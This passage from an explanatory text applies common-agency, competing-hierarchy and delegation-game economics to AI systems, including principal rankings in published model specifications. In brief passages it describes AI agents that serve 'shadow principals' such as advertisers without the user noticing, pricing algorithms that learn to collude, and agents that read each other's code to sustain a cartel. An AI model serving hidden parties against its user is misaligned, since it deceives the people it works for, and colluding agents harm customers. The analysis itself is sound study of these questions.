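The good split is efficient because it is worth 12 in total. In the wasteful equilibrium, each group bids 7 for the whole night and nothing for the split. The company is indifferent between the two bids and gives the night to the first group, which keeps 1. The second group gets nothing. Neither group can do better by changing only its own bid. To bring about the good split, one group would have to bid 7 for it, but the split is worth only 6 to each group.

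In the efficient equilibrium, the company can collect 3 from any of the first three uses, and it chooses the good split. The first group keeps 5 and the second keeps 4. Both groups are better off than before, and the company gets 3 instead of 7.

To tell the two apart, Bernheim and Whinston defined a "truthful" offer. The word has nothing to do with honesty here. An offer is truthful if it changes from one action to another by exactly as much as the principal's own benefit does, except that it never falls below zero. In symbols, if *s*\* is the action the agent chooses, *G*(*s*) the principal's benefit from action *s*, and *t*(*s*) her offer for it, then

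*t*(*s*) = max(0, *t*(*s*\*) + *G*(*s*) − *G*(*s*\*))

In the efficient equilibrium, the first group offers 1 for the good split. The whole night is worth 2 more to it, so its truthful offer for the whole night is 3, which matches its bid. The second group's offers are truthful too. In the wasteful equilibrium, the first group pays 7 for the whole night. The good split is worth 2 less to it, so it would truthfully offer 5 for the split. The second group gets nothing and pays nothing, so it would truthfully offer 6. The company could then collect 11 from the good split instead of 7 from the whole night and would choose the split, so a truthful equilibrium can't have the wasteful outcome.

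This works in general because a principal whose offer is truthful keeps the same amount under every action she bids for. Whatever an action adds to the principals' benefits therefore goes to the agent, so an agent that maximises its income also maximises the total. Prat and Rustichini report that a truthful equilibrium always exists with one agent. Dixit, Grossman and Helpman report in *Common Agency and Coordination* that truthful offers lead to an efficient action even when the principals' payoffs can't be transferred like money. That helps if the principals offer an AI system something other than cash.

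It is less clear whether real principals would make truthful offers. A truthful offer is always among a principal's best replies to the others' offers, and if the two research groups could talk, they would surely move from the wasteful equilibrium to the efficient one. But the groups bid separately. The first group pays nothing for a serious bid on the split unless the split is chosen, and it gains nothing unless the second group also bids seriously. In *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence*, Bernheim and Whinston (1986) describe a closely related auction of a divisible object with six equilibria, four of them inefficient. They found that a little uncertainty about the other bidder need not remove the inefficient ones. If each bidder expects the other to treat the object as indivisible, neither has a reason to bid on the parts.

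Having the groups make their offers in turn avoids inefficiency more reliably. Prat and Rustichini (1998) prove in *Sequential Common Agency* that every equilibrium is then efficient. Suppose the first research group goes first and offers 1 for the good split and nothing for anything else. The second group can have the good split for free, which gives it 6, or pay 1 for the whole night, which also leaves it with 6. It accepts the split. The groups keep 5 and 6, and the company gets only 1. An AI company that sets the bidding rules would therefore have a reason to prefer simultaneous offers, even though they can lead to an inefficient outcome.

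### Several principals who pay for one result

So far, everyone can see how the company uses the night. But often the principals see only a result, not the agent's effort. The model with noise, from the section on one human and one AI, extends to this case, with *n* principals who benefit from the same output. Principal *i* gains *B*ᵢ from each unit and pays the agent a bonus rate of *b*ᵢ. The benefits add up to *B* and the bonus rates to *b*.

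The agent cares only about the sum, so it supplies an effort of *b*/*c*. Each principal can adjust a fixed fee, which means she does best by maximising her own payoff and the agent's taken together. The bonuses from the other principals are income for this pair. Their joint surplus is

(*B*ᵢ + *b* − *b*ᵢ) × *b*/*c* − *b*²/(2*c*) − *rb*²σ²/2

The other principals' rates, *b* − *b*ᵢ, are fixed from her point of view. Setting the slope to zero gives

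*B*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ = *rc*σ²*b*

There is one such equation for each principal. Adding them up gives *B* − *b* = *nrc*σ²*b*, and so

*b* = *B*/(1 + *nrc*σ²)

The table uses the earlier values, in which *r*, *c*, σ² and the total benefit *B* are all 1.

| Number of principals | Summed bonus rate | Surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 0.16 |

The total benefit is the same in every row, and only the number of principals who share it changes. A principal who raises her bonus has to compensate the agent for all the extra risk through the fixed fee, but she gets only her share of the extra output. With more principals, each share is smaller.

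The formula is a one-output version of a result that Bentz (1999), in *Essays in the Theory of Organizational Structure*, credits to Holmström and Milgrom for two principals and to Avinash Dixit for any number. When the principals contract separately, the effect is the same as multiplying the agent's risk aversion by the number of principals. Dixit wanted to explain why pay in government agencies depends so little on results. A public agency typically answers to several authorities, such as a legislature, a president and the courts, and their combined reward for good work is weak even if each wants good work.

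Some principals may reward the agent for doing less. If one principal gets 0.9 of the benefit and another 0.1, the equations give bonus rates of about 0.57 and −0.23. The second principal takes a cut of the bonus the first one pays and gives the agent a fixed sum in return, which in effect insures the agent against the risk in that bonus.

Bernheim and Whinston suggest putting an intermediary between the principals and the agent. The principals pay the intermediary, who must be risk-neutral, and the intermediary alone writes the agent's contract. With four principals, this would raise the bonus rate from 1/5 back to 1/2. The arrangement fails if the principals can still deal with the agent directly, because each would again undo part of the common contract. A firm whose departments all use one AI provider could make its purchasing office the intermediary, provided the departments had no side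 arrangements with the provider.

Bernheim and Whinston prove that the principals together pay the least that would get the agent to do whatever it ends up doing. If they were paying more, any one of them could write an offer that cancels out the others' and substitutes a cheaper package, so overpaying can't be an equilibrium. The principals may still buy the wrong amount of effort.

### When the agent doesn't mind risk

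If the agent doesn't mind risk, *r* is zero and the summed bonus rate is *B* for any number of principals. A large AI company should be close to this case. The formula agrees with Bernheim and Whinston's general result that, apart from special cases, separate principals do as well as united ones exactly when united principals would lose nothing from not seeing the agent's effort.

This result depends on an arrangement that few AI companies would accept. Each principal in effect sells her part of the firm to the agent, which then loses money when things go badly. In *Reform for Sale*, a study of lobbying, Lefebvre and Martimort (2023) object that such an arrangement would require a politician to compensate an interest group whenever a decision hurt it. They therefore allow payments only from the principals to the agent, and the free riding returns even though the agent is indifferent to risk.

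For example, suppose repairing a piece of software is worth 60 in total to the customers who depend on it. An AI company can repair it with probability *p* at a cost of 50*p*². If the customers' bonuses for success add up to *T*, the company chooses *p* = *T*/100. Effort is efficient when *T* is 60. A single customer who got the whole benefit would offer a bonus of 30, because raising it further would cost her more than the better chance of a repair is worth. Two customers with 30 each at stake offer 10 each, for a total of 20. Four customers with 15 each at stake offer 3 each, for a total of 12. The total bonuses are a half, a third and a fifth of the total benefit, as in the table above, but here the floor on payments causes the shortfall, rather than risk.

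Lefebvre and Martimort also find that some principals pay nothing. If one customer has 42 at stake and the other 18, the large customer pays 21 for a successful repair. The small one pays nothing, because the company already earns more from success than the 18 the repair is worth to her. She still benefits if the repair succeeds, but she doesn't influence how hard the company tries. Counting an AI system's users may therefore overstate how many principals influence it.

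Losses can be much larger than these. *Incomplete Information VCG Contracts for Common Agency* (Alon, Lavi and colleagues, 2021) constructs cases in which *n* principals who make ordinary offers get only about 1/*n* of the best possible total. In other cases, even the best equilibrium yields only about half.

All these models assume that the principals know what the agent can do, which is one of the assumptions that are doubtful for AI. *Robust Contracts in Common Agency* (Marku, Ocampo and Tondji, 2022) drops this assumption. Its principals know only some of the agent's options and judge a contract by the worst that could happen if there are others. Each principal's best contract then makes her own payoff a linear function of the agent's total income, so that the agent can't use an option she doesn't know about to enrich itself at her expense. An equilibrium always exists, but the surplus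 is lower than if the principals wrote one contract together. These contracts also protect the principals only against actions that leave the measure of output accurate. They would be no better than other contracts at stopping the salesman Bob's sham orders, which look like large sales but are worth nothing.

### Customers who see only their own work

Most customers of an AI company have their own tasks, and each sees only the result of her own. In this case, the prediction changes and can even reverse.

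Bentz sets out Holmström and Milgrom's model, in which one agent does two tasks for two principals, each of whom can pay only for her own task. If work on one task makes the other neither harder nor easier, separate contracts do no harm. If the tasks compete for the agent's attention, a principal who raises her bonus draws effort away from the other task, and the other principal has to raise hers to get it back. Both bonuses end up higher than the two principals would have chosen together. If work on one task makes the other easier, each principal relies partly on the other's bonus, and both bonuses end up too low.

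The numbers below are for a case in which each unit of output is worth 1, *r*σ² is 1, and an extra unit of effort on one task changes the marginal cost of effort on the other task half as much as it changes the marginal cost on the same task.

| How the tasks affect each other | Bonus rate with separate contracts | Bonus rate with a joint contract |
|---|---|---|
| They compete | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| They are independent | 0.50 | 0.50 |
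| They help each other | 0.57 | 0.67 |

Tasks on one AI system probably compete whenever computing power is scarce, because a processor can't work for two customers at the same moment. So Dixit's explanation of weak incentives should apply to a group that shares one AI system for one purpose, but not to the separate customers of a busy AI company, who are more likely to bid too much against one another.

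A simulation by Qi (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Dual Contract*, is consistent with this. Two learning algorithms acted as the principals of a single agent and learned which contracts to offer by trial and error, without instructions to collude or compete. They learned to act together when their profits were closely aligned, keeping more for themselves and giving the agent weaker incentives, but competition strengthened the incentives when their interests diverged. Because the algorithms made the offers, the experiment provides little evidence about how an AI system responds to them. It suggests that principals can arrive at such contracts without knowing any theory, and that companies which let algorithms set their offers to a common supplier might collude without intending to.

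### Why each principal needs a menu

When there is only one principal, economists use the revelation principle to simplify contract design. Suppose the agent knows its own costs and the principal doesn't. Under any contract she offers, however complicated, the agent will pick an outcome that depends on those costs. She could instead ask the agent for its costs and promise the outcome it would have picked. The agent has no reason to lie, because a lie would only get it an outcome that it could have picked under the original contract but didn't. So she only needs to consider contracts that assign one outcome to each possible report.

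This fails with several principals, because what the agent wants from one of them also depends on the others' offers. If a contract's terms depend only on the costs the agent reports, they can't change when a rival changes its offer.

Martimort and Stole's example is a manufacturer, the agent, that supplies two competing retailers. Suppose, for illustration, that the shop price is 12 minus the total quantity, and that making a total of *Q* units costs *Q*²/2. Everyone knows these costs, so applying the revelation principle would mean that each retailer offers a single payment for a single quantity. If the manufacturer must accept both offers or neither, each retailer buys 2.4 units and earns about 11.5 in the equilibrium with single offers.

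Suppose instead that each retailer offers a price list, and that the second retailer's list pays 6 for each additional unit. If the first retailer orders a little less to push up the shop price, the manufacturer will make that much more for the second retailer, so the shop price won't move and the first retailer gains nothing by holding back. If both retailers use such lists, they buy 3 units each and earn only 9. The entries that neither retailer uses still affect the result, because they determine how the manufacturer would react if the other retailer changed its order.

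The solution is to let every principal offer a menu, a list of actions with a payment for each, from which the agent chooses. Martimort and Stole explain that further messages between agent and principal would add nothing, because they would matter only through the resulting action and payment, which the menu already contains. Menus matter even more if the manufacturer may also deal with one retailer alone. Retailers limited to single offers can then only compete for the exclusive right to the manufacturer's goods until neither earns anything, whereas menus let them share the market.

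Menus bring a new difficulty because they allow almost any quantity to be an equilibrium. In the example, every order between 2.4 and 3 units per retailer is possible. Hidden information narrows the range. When the retailers are unsure of the manufacturer's costs, the manufacturer would choose each menu entry at some possible cost level, so a retailer that adds an extravagant entry may have to pay for it. In *Truthful Revelation Mechanisms for Simultaneous Common Agency Games*, Pavan and Calzolari rebuild the revelation principle in an extended form. It covers the equilibria that usually interest economists, but covering every equilibrium takes more complicated mechanisms.

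### Ranked principals

The developers of today's AI models have mostly avoided bidding. They rank the principals instead.

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, puts OpenAI's rules first, then instructions from developers who build applications on the models, and then instructions from users. Anthropic's constitution, the corresponding document for its model Claude, names Anthropic, operators (the businesses that build on Claude) and users as principals and generally gives them weight in that order. The order isn't strict, since an operator may limit what Claude does for users but can't turn it against users' basic interests.

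Ranking the principals removes the main weakness of common agency, which is that it has many equilibria. Principals don't have to guess each other's bids, and the ranking works even if payments don't influence the AI. It also prevents a user from paying the AI to break a safety rule.

But a ranking is not efficient in general. If the first research group outranks the second, it takes the whole night, for a total of 8. If the second outranks the first, the total is 7. Neither ranking leads to the good split, which is worth 12, because the group on top has no reason to consider the other's loss. Payments between the groups could fix this. The second group could give the first 3 to accept the split, leaving the first with 9 and the second with 3. Operators do pay AI developers, and users often pay operators, but these payments happen outside the conversation and usually settle general terms,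 not a particular conflict.

The top principal can also set limits and leave the remaining choices to those below. If the first group rules out only the option that gives the second group the whole night, the second group picks the good split. An operator does roughly this when it restricts Claude to questions about the operator's products and lets the user choose which ones to ask. The first group gives up 2 by not taking the whole night itself, so it would need another reason to be generous, such as an operator has when its users can leave.

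A ranking also doesn't settle disagreements between principals of the same rank, such as two users in one chat. OpenAI's document lets a later instruction replace an earlier one of the same rank. That suits a single user who changes her mind, but when two users disagree it favours whoever speaks last. Anthropic's constitution lets the operator tell Claude, for example, that one user is in charge of a project's design and another of its budget. This works as long as the operator has foreseen the disagreement.

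Without a ranking, models have settled such conflicts differently, as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did in Phelps and Ranson's shopping task. Developers have since trained their models to follow a ranking, so newer models may well do better.

A ranking also helps the user less if she doesn't know who is above her. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for developers, platforms or advertisers whose interests an AI agent may serve without its user noticing. Common agency models don't fit this case, because the research groups in the example each choose the best reply to what the other is offering, and a user can't reply to an offer she doesn't know about.

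The analysis so far treats the AI model as the agent and the company that runs it as the highest-ranked principal. If the company is instead the agent, its business customers are principals of equal rank who compete for its computing power and attention. This is common agency in the economists' sense, even though the model the company sells ranks its principals in a strict order.

### How a group settles what it wants

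Common agency models assume that each principal knows what every action is worth to her and can offer payments to influence what the agent does. A project team that shares an AI assistant usually makes no such payments. Its members tell the assistant what they want, and someone has to combine their requests into one decision.

If the AI system asks everyone how much each option is worth and chooses the one with the highest total, a group can gain by exaggerating. Honest answers would give the two research groups the good split. But if the first group claims that a whole night is worth 13 to it instead of 8, that option's reported total is 13, against 12 for the split, and the first group gets the night. It gains 2 and the second group loses 6.

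Social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, explains why this is hard to avoid. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if at least three options can win, then under any voting rule that doesn't just follow one person, someone can sometimes gain by misstating her preferences. The result doesn't cover rules that involve chance. For example, giving each research group an equal chance of deciding leaves no reason to lie, but it never produces the good split.

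Computer scientists study this problem in AI using multi-principal assistance games. In an assistance game, an AI system tries to do what a human wants, which it has to learn from the human's behavior. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends this to several humans with different wishes. The humans now have a reason to mislead the system, but if they have to show their preferences through real choices, misleading it means giving up options they prefer, which limits how far they will go. The model covers the step that common agency leaves out, but it assumes the AI system has no interests of its own beyond serving the humans.

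Payments can also discourage exaggeration. In an old scheme from auction theory, each participant pays for the loss that her presence causes the others. Without the first research group, the second would have the whole night, worth 7. With the good split it has 6, so the first group pays 1. By the same reasoning, the second group pays 2. These payments are the same as in the efficient equilibrium, but now neither group has to guess what the other will do. If the first group exaggerated to get the whole night, it would owe the 7 that the second group loses, and its gain after payment would be 1 instead of 5.

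Alon and colleagues extend this scheme to agents whose effort is hidden. The principals tell a central platform how much they value each result, and the platform computes what each of them owes for it. Each principal then does best by reporting honestly, and the agent does what is best for the group. In some cases, however, no payments of this kind can both spare the agent from ever having to pay and leave every principal willing to take part. Alon and colleagues provide an algorithm that tests whether this is true of a given case. An AI company already deals with all of its customers and could run such a platform, but it would be computing its own income, so the customers would need some way to check its calculations.

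### The cell under the five tests

Common agency matches the parties and the links between them when separate customers use one AI company, or when the members of a group each pay for a shared service. It doesn't fit a developer, a business and a user who give ranked instructions to one model, or a team that votes.

If the agent is a company, it is reasonable to assume that it responds to the sum of the offers. The assumption that the principals make the offers is weaker, because AI companies mostly set their own prices and only large customers negotiate. An AI model trained to follow a ranking doesn't weigh offers, and its developer would consider it a serious fault if it did.

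When the principals can see what the agent does, an efficient equilibrium exists. For actions they can't see, Bernheim and Whinston could prove only in special cases that an equilibrium exists, though they found no counterexample. The models with fixed shares of output, such as Marku and colleagues', do have an equilibrium.

Definite predictions are hard when actions are visible. Both outcomes in the night example are equilibria, and an economist who predicts the good split is also assuming that offers are truthful. Hidden effort makes prediction easier. Lefebvre and Martimort point out that when every result can occur whatever the agent does, a principal may have to pay for any result she has bid on. This removes the careless bids that support wasteful equilibria. The bonus formula also gives a definite, testable prediction that four customers who contract separately for one shared result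 should together offer less than one customer with the same total benefit.

Nobody seems to have tested this prediction with AI companies or AI systems. Qi's algorithms learned to make offers only in a simulation. An experimenter could give a language model a task with a measured result, let one, two or four people set its bonuses separately, and compare the total bonuses. That would test the people more than the model. To test the model, the experimenter would have to vary how a fixed total bonus is divided among the principals and see whether the model's effort stays the same, as it should under the theory.

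## Several humans, each with an AI of their own: competing hierarchies

Two companies make the same kind of battery, and each lets its own AI system decide how many to produce. Each owner gives instructions only to her own system, but both systems sell into the same market, so every battery one of them makes lowers the price of the other's batteries. Economists call this arrangement competing hierarchies. An owner can't pay her rival's system to produce less, so she can only change her own system's instructions and hope the rival's system reacts.

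### Why an owner may want a biased agent

When there is only one principal, she usually loses something if her agent's goals differ from hers. Vickers (1985), in *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm*, argued that a principal with rivals may gain from the difference.

One of Vickers's examples is a company that wants to keep a newcomer out of its market. Suppose the company earns 10 if it is alone, 4 if it shares the market peacefully and 1 if it starts a price war. The newcomer gains by entering only if there is no price war. An owner who decided herself would share the market, because 4 is more than 1, so the newcomer would enter. A manager who hates losing customers would start the price war. If the newcomer knows that such a manager is in charge, it stays away, and the owner earns 10.

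Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, asked what happens when all the competing owners choose their managers' incentives in this way. In the battery market, suppose that each battery earns 30 minus the total number that the two companies make. If the companies make *q*₁ and *q*₂, the first company's profit is

*q*₁(30 − *q*₁ − *q*₂)

An owner who decides for herself maximizes her profit by making (30 − *q*₂)/2 batteries. If both owners do this, each makes 10 batteries, each battery earns 10, and each company's profit is 100.

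Now suppose each owner publicly tells her AI system to act as if every battery earned *b* more than it really does. The first system then makes (30 + *b*₁ − *q*₂)/2. Solving this together with the equation for the second system gives

*q*₁ = (30 + 2*b*₁ − *b*₂)/3

A higher *b*₁ makes the first system produce more, and the second system responds by producing less. The first company's real profit is (30 + 2*b*₁ − *b*₂)(30 − *b*₁ − *b*₂)/9, which is largest when 30 − 4*b*₁ − *b*₂ = 0. The same condition holds for the second company with the roles reversed, so both owners choose *b* = 6. Each system then makes 12 batteries, each battery earns 6, and each company's profit falls to 72.

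| Goals | Batteries made | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| Both systems maximise profit | 10 and 10 | 100 and 100 |
| The first is aggressive (*b* = 6), the second maximises profit | 14 and 8 | 112 and 64 |
| Both are aggressive | 12 and 12 | 72 and 72 |

If the owners can choose only between these two goals, they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each earns more by choosing the aggressive goal whatever the other does, but both earn less if both choose it than if neither does. An aggressive goal raises an owner's profit from 100 to 112 if her rival's system maximises profit, and from 64 to 72 if her rival's system is aggressive. Customers benefit when both systems are aggressive, because the systems make 24 batteries instead of 20. The owners' combined profit would be highest, at 225, if their systems made only 15 batteries in total.

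In Fershtman and Judd's model, managers' pay depends on sales as well as profit, which has the same effect as *b*. An owner has to pay a manager's bonus and recover the money through a lower salary, but with an AI system she only has to write a different goal.

The result reverses when companies choose prices and sell slightly different products, so owners benefit from biasing their agents and customers pay more. Suppose each company sells 30 − 2*p* + *p*′ units, where *p* is its own price and *p*′ its rival's, and production costs nothing. If both maximise profit, each charges 10 and earns 200. A company that publicly makes its agent reluctant to sell will charge more, and its rival will raise its price too. When both owners choose their agents' goals this way, prices rise to about 10.9 and profits to about 208.

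Fershtman and Judd also found that owners who compete over quantities bias their managers less when the owners are uncertain about costs, and more when the companies' costs tend to move together. Two companies that rent computing power from the same supplier will probably have costs that move together, which would strengthen the bias.

### Goals that rivals can't see

The aggressive goal raises profit only because the rival's system makes fewer batteries in response. If the rival doesn't know about the goal, its system keeps making 10. The aggressive system then makes 13, each battery earns 7, and the owner's profit is 91 instead of 100. When goals are secret, both owners should therefore tell their systems to maximize profit alone, in which case each system makes 10 batteries and each owner earns 100. Secrecy leaves the owners better off when they compete over quantities and worse off when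 they compete over prices.

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, shows that a secret contract cannot commit an agent if everyone knows that some contract fully solves the ordinary problems between principal and agent, and that both have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz considers these conditions unlikely to hold. If they fail, parts of the contract that deal only with effort or risk can also commit the agent against outsiders. For example, suppose a buyer's negotiator dislikes risk and therefore receives only a small share of any savings. A seller who understands this can guess, even without seeing the contract, that the negotiator won't try very hard.

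It is harder to show that companies tie pay to revenue in order to commit themselves to more aggressive behaviour. There was no empirical evidence of this before Bloomfield set out to test the idea in a University of Chicago dissertation.

Even a public contract may not be believable. Suppose both owners announce the aggressive goal, and one then secretly tells her system to maximise profit. Her rival still makes 12 batteries, but her own system makes 9. Each battery earns 9, so her profit is 81 instead of 72. Both owners can work this out, so neither should believe the other's announcement.

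Bernard Caillaud, Bruno Jullien and Pierre Picard showed in 1995 that a public contract can still have some effect even if the parties may renegotiate it in secret. Their argument requires an agent with private information, for example about its costs. A principal who doesn't know those costs usually holds production down when they are high, because this reduces the rent she has to leave the agent when they are low. But the agent can refuse a new contract and insist on the public one. If the public contract is generous, the principal has to leave the agent a large rent anyway, so she gains less by holding production down. A rival that sees the generous contract can therefore expect higher production. This helps an owner who competes over quantities, since she wants her rival to expect her to make a lot of batteries, but not an owner who competes over prices and wants to look less aggressive.

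### Whether an AI system's goal is easier to see

An AI system's goal is easier to publish than a manager's motives, and a rival can study the system in ways it can't study a manager. The rival can often buy access to the same model and run thousands of practice negotiations. It can also read the developer's published rules for the model. But those rules are the same for every customer, so they don't reveal the owner's instructions, which are usually in a private prompt.

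An owner can also change a prompt in seconds without leaving any trace that an outsider could find. Changing a manager's contract takes longer, needs the manager's consent, and, at a listed company, may have to be disclosed in the next annual report. Caillaud and colleagues' argument doesn't apply if the agent is the AI system itself, because the system can't hold its owner to the announced goal. It may still apply if the agent is a company that runs the system under a contract the company can enforce.

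Full disclosure to the rival wouldn't fully solve the problem. An owner could let a neutral company run her system and confirm that the prompt hasn't changed. This would prove which instructions the system received, but the model might not follow them as the rival expects. For commitment purposes, an AI system's goal is therefore probably less visible than a top manager's pay, even though the system is easier to test.

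Behaviour that comes from training is an exception, because an owner can't easily remove it with a prompt. If a developer trains a model never to bluff, everyone who bargains with it can know this, and an owner who uses it is committed to honest bargaining even if she would rather bluff. Katz's argument applies here, since the developer adopted the rule for other reasons but it also affects how rivals behave. The commitment may hurt the owner. In the experiments by Kirshner and colleagues, language models gave more priority to reaching an agreement than people did, and a rival who knows this can hold out for a better price.

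### Agents that read one another's code

Computer programs can commit in a way that managers can't, because one program can read another before it acts. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studied games in which each player submits a program, and each program can examine the others' text. In the battery market, both owners could submit this program:

If the other program is identical to this one, make 7.5 batteries. Otherwise, make 10.

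If both submit it, each company earns 112.5, which is half of the highest possible total. If one owner submits anything else, the other's program produces 10 units, and the most the owner who deviated can earn is 100. So neither has a reason to change her program, and they reach the cartel outcome without meeting again or going to court.

Tennenholtz proved that this works far beyond the prisoner's dilemma. Each player has a floor, which is the lowest payoff the others can jointly force on it when it responds as well as it can. Every outcome that gives each player at least its floor is the result of some program equilibrium. The programs carry out the agreed choices if all their texts match, and they punish any player whose text differs.

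The programs in Tennenholtz's model randomise independently, which rules out some useful agreements. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) give an example in *A commitment folk theorem*. Two players can each fight or give way. If both fight, each gets 2. If one fights and the other gives way, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both give way, neither gets anything. If a fair coin toss decided who gives way, each would get 5 on average. If the players randomise independently, each with the same probability of fighting, the most each can expect is 3.125, because they sometimes both fight or both give way.

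Kalai and colleagues let the players' commitment devices run a joint lottery. In the simplest lottery, each side picks 0 or 1 at random, and one player gives way if the numbers match and the other if they differ. Neither side can change the odds as long as the other picks at random. With such lotteries, two players can reach every average of the game's outcomes that gives each player at least the payoff the other could hold it to. Either player may also decline to commit and play the original game.

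Commitments that depend on each other can also be contradictory. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise a price $50 below the other's, which no pair of prices can satisfy. The researchers avoid this by making each commitment depend on the text of the other rather than on the resulting price.

Comparing texts is fragile, because a single extra space makes two otherwise identical programs count as different. Programs could instead run each other to see what the other does, but if each starts by running the other, neither ever finishes. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld proposed a solution in 2019. With a small probability, the program cooperates without running the other one. Otherwise, it runs the other program to see how it would respond to this one, and does the same, so the chain of simulations eventually ends. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*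 extends this approach to many more outcomes, but proves that programs of this kind can't achieve every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem unless they share a source of random numbers.

These results apply most directly to short programs whose behaviour is clear from their text. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers and on a prompt that may contain the owner's lowest acceptable price. An owner might have to reveal that price to let the other side read her agent. She could instead have the language model write a short program that makes the final decision, and show the other side only that program. The customers of the two battery companies, however, would be better off if the systems couldn't read each other.

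### Two principals and no equilibrium

The owners in the battery market always have an equilibrium. Roger Myerson gave an example in 1982 showing that competing hierarchies in general may not have one. *Existence of Equilibrium Mechanisms in Generalized Principal-Agent Problems with Interacting Teams* (Roberson, 2026) retells the example.

There are two principals, each with one agent. Suppose each agent is an AI system that has studied its company's market and knows whether project A or project B suits it, with each equally likely. The system reports what it has learned, and its principal has committed to a rule that uses the report to choose project A, project B or a third project, C. The rule may involve chance, and it is incentive compatible if the system does best by reporting truthfully.

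The difficulty is that this condition depends on the other principal's rule. If the other principal always chooses C, a system tells the truth under any rule that makes C equally likely after both reports. Once there is any chance that the other principal will choose A or B, however small, many of these rules stop working. The principals' best responses then form a cycle:

1. If the second principal always chooses C, the first does best to follow her system's report, choosing A after a report of A and B after a report of B.
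2. If the first principal follows the report, the second does best to follow her own system's report too.
3. If the second principal follows the report, she sometimes chooses A or B, and the first then does best to choose C always.
4. If the first principal always chooses C, the second does best to choose C always, which leads back to the first step.

Randomising doesn't help the principals escape this cycle, though it does help players in many other games. A goalkeeper and a penalty taker, for example, can each choose a side at random. If the second principal always chooses C, the first follows the report, and the second then wants to follow her own report. If she chooses A or B with even a tiny probability, the first always chooses C, and the second then wants to always choose C too. In both cases she wants to change her rule, so there is no equilibrium.

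Roberson looks for conditions that rule out this kind of failure when teams compete. Each principal has a team of agents with private abilities and hidden actions. She recommends an action to each agent and decides how to divide the team's winnings. Roberson adds structure to Myerson's setting by specifying how everyone's abilities and actions determine what each team wins. An equilibrium exists under four kinds of condition:

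- The possible abilities, actions, winnings and rewards lie within limits, and each set includes its boundaries.
- A small change in abilities or actions changes the odds of each result only slightly.
- The ways of dividing the winnings change smoothly with the amount won, and any mixture of two permitted divisions is also permitted.
- Payoffs are bounded and never jump.

The proof depends on how one measures the difference between two contracts. Earlier work counted two contracts as close if they led to similar results when every agent was honest and obedient. Roberson also requires that an agent who lies or disobeys could bring about similar results under both. Without this requirement, two contracts could count as close even though only one gives an agent a reason to cheat.

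These conditions fit many contests. In Roberson's example, teams compete for one prize. In a common version, each team's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, with effort weighted by ability. A team that supplies three quarters of this weighted total has a 75 percent chance of winning, and slightly more effort raises that chance slightly. An auction in which the highest bid always wins breaks the second condition, because one extra cent can turn a certain loss into a certain win. Many AI agents will probably work in similar markets, where the cheapest offer gets the whole order. An equilibrium may still exist there, but Roberson's conditions don't guarantee it.

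Several versions of the revelation principle still hold here, which makes contract design simpler in one respect than in common agency. *Interacting mechanisms* (Forges, Koessler and Salamanca, 2024) shows this by developing Myerson's model of principals who each propose a mechanism to their own agents.

### When loyal, capable agents aren't enough

In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) ask what it takes for several humans to do well in a delegation game. In such a game, each human has exactly one AI system, only the systems act, and humans and systems may value the outcomes differently. The model has no contracts and takes the systems' preferences as given.

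In one example, two self-driving cars each choose between the Autobahn and a beachfront road. A car scores 6 for the Autobahn and 2 for the beachfront. If both take the same road, congestion lowers each car's score by 3 on the Autobahn or 2 on the beachfront. Whatever the other car does, the Autobahn gives the higher score, so both take it and score 3 each. If one of them took the beachfront, the average score would be 4.

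Sourbut and colleagues call this a cooperation problem. A control problem arises if a car doesn't do what its passenger wants. Suppose the first passenger likes the view, so the beachfront is worth 6 to her and the Autobahn 2, and congestion reduces payoffs by the same amounts as before. A car that did what she wanted would take the beachfront, and both passengers would get 6. Her actual car takes the Autobahn, so she gets −1 and the other passenger gets 3.

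Both kinds of problem can come from preferences or from ability, which leads to four measures. Each runs from 0 to 1.

| Measure | What it compares | Example with the two cars |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment | a system's preferences and its own human's | 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are opposite |
| Individual capability | a system's result and the best and worst it could have got, given what the others do | 0.5 if a car chooses at random while the other is on the beachfront |
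| Collective alignment | the systems' preferences with one another | below 1, since each car wants the Autobahn to itself |
| Collective capability | the systems' average result and the range from the worst equilibrium to the best possible average | 0.5 if capable cars average 3.5 |

Before comparing preferences, Sourbut and colleagues shift and rescale the scores, because doubling all of a car's scores wouldn't change what it prefers. If *û* and *u* are the rescaled scores of a human and her system, and ‖ ‖ measures the size of the difference, individual alignment is

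1 − ‖*û* − *u*‖/2

They then prove that the humans can end up with almost the worst possible result even when each system is perfectly capable and perfectly aligned with its own human. Suppose two systems can each hold back or push ahead. If both hold back, each human gets 100. If both push ahead, each gets 1. If only one pushes ahead, its human gets 101 and the other gets nothing. Each system does better for its own human by pushing ahead, whatever the other does, so both push ahead and each human gets 1 instead of 100.

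Making the systems' preferences more similar doesn't always help either. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the loss can remain almost total even as collective alignment approaches 1. The traveller's dilemma shows how this can happen. Two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100, and both receive the lower number. If the numbers differ, the player who named the lower one also gets 2, and the other loses 2. Both want the numbers to be high, but each gains by naming a number just below the other's, so the only equilibrium is for both to name 2.

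For any level of error, however small, there are games in which perfectly rational systems reach the best result for everyone, but systems that make errors of that size may end up close to the worst one.

Even if all the AI systems are loyal, capable and good at cooperating, they may not produce the highest total value for the humans. Suppose two assistants choose a meeting time. The morning is worth 10 to Ann and nothing to Ben, and the afternoon is worth 6 to Ben and nothing to Ann. Ben's assistant ranks the times as he does, but its developer scored outcomes on a scale twice as large, so it counts the afternoon as 12. Assistants that maximise the sum of their own scores will choose the afternoon. Neither human could do better without the other doing worse, but the total value to the humans is 6 instead of 10.

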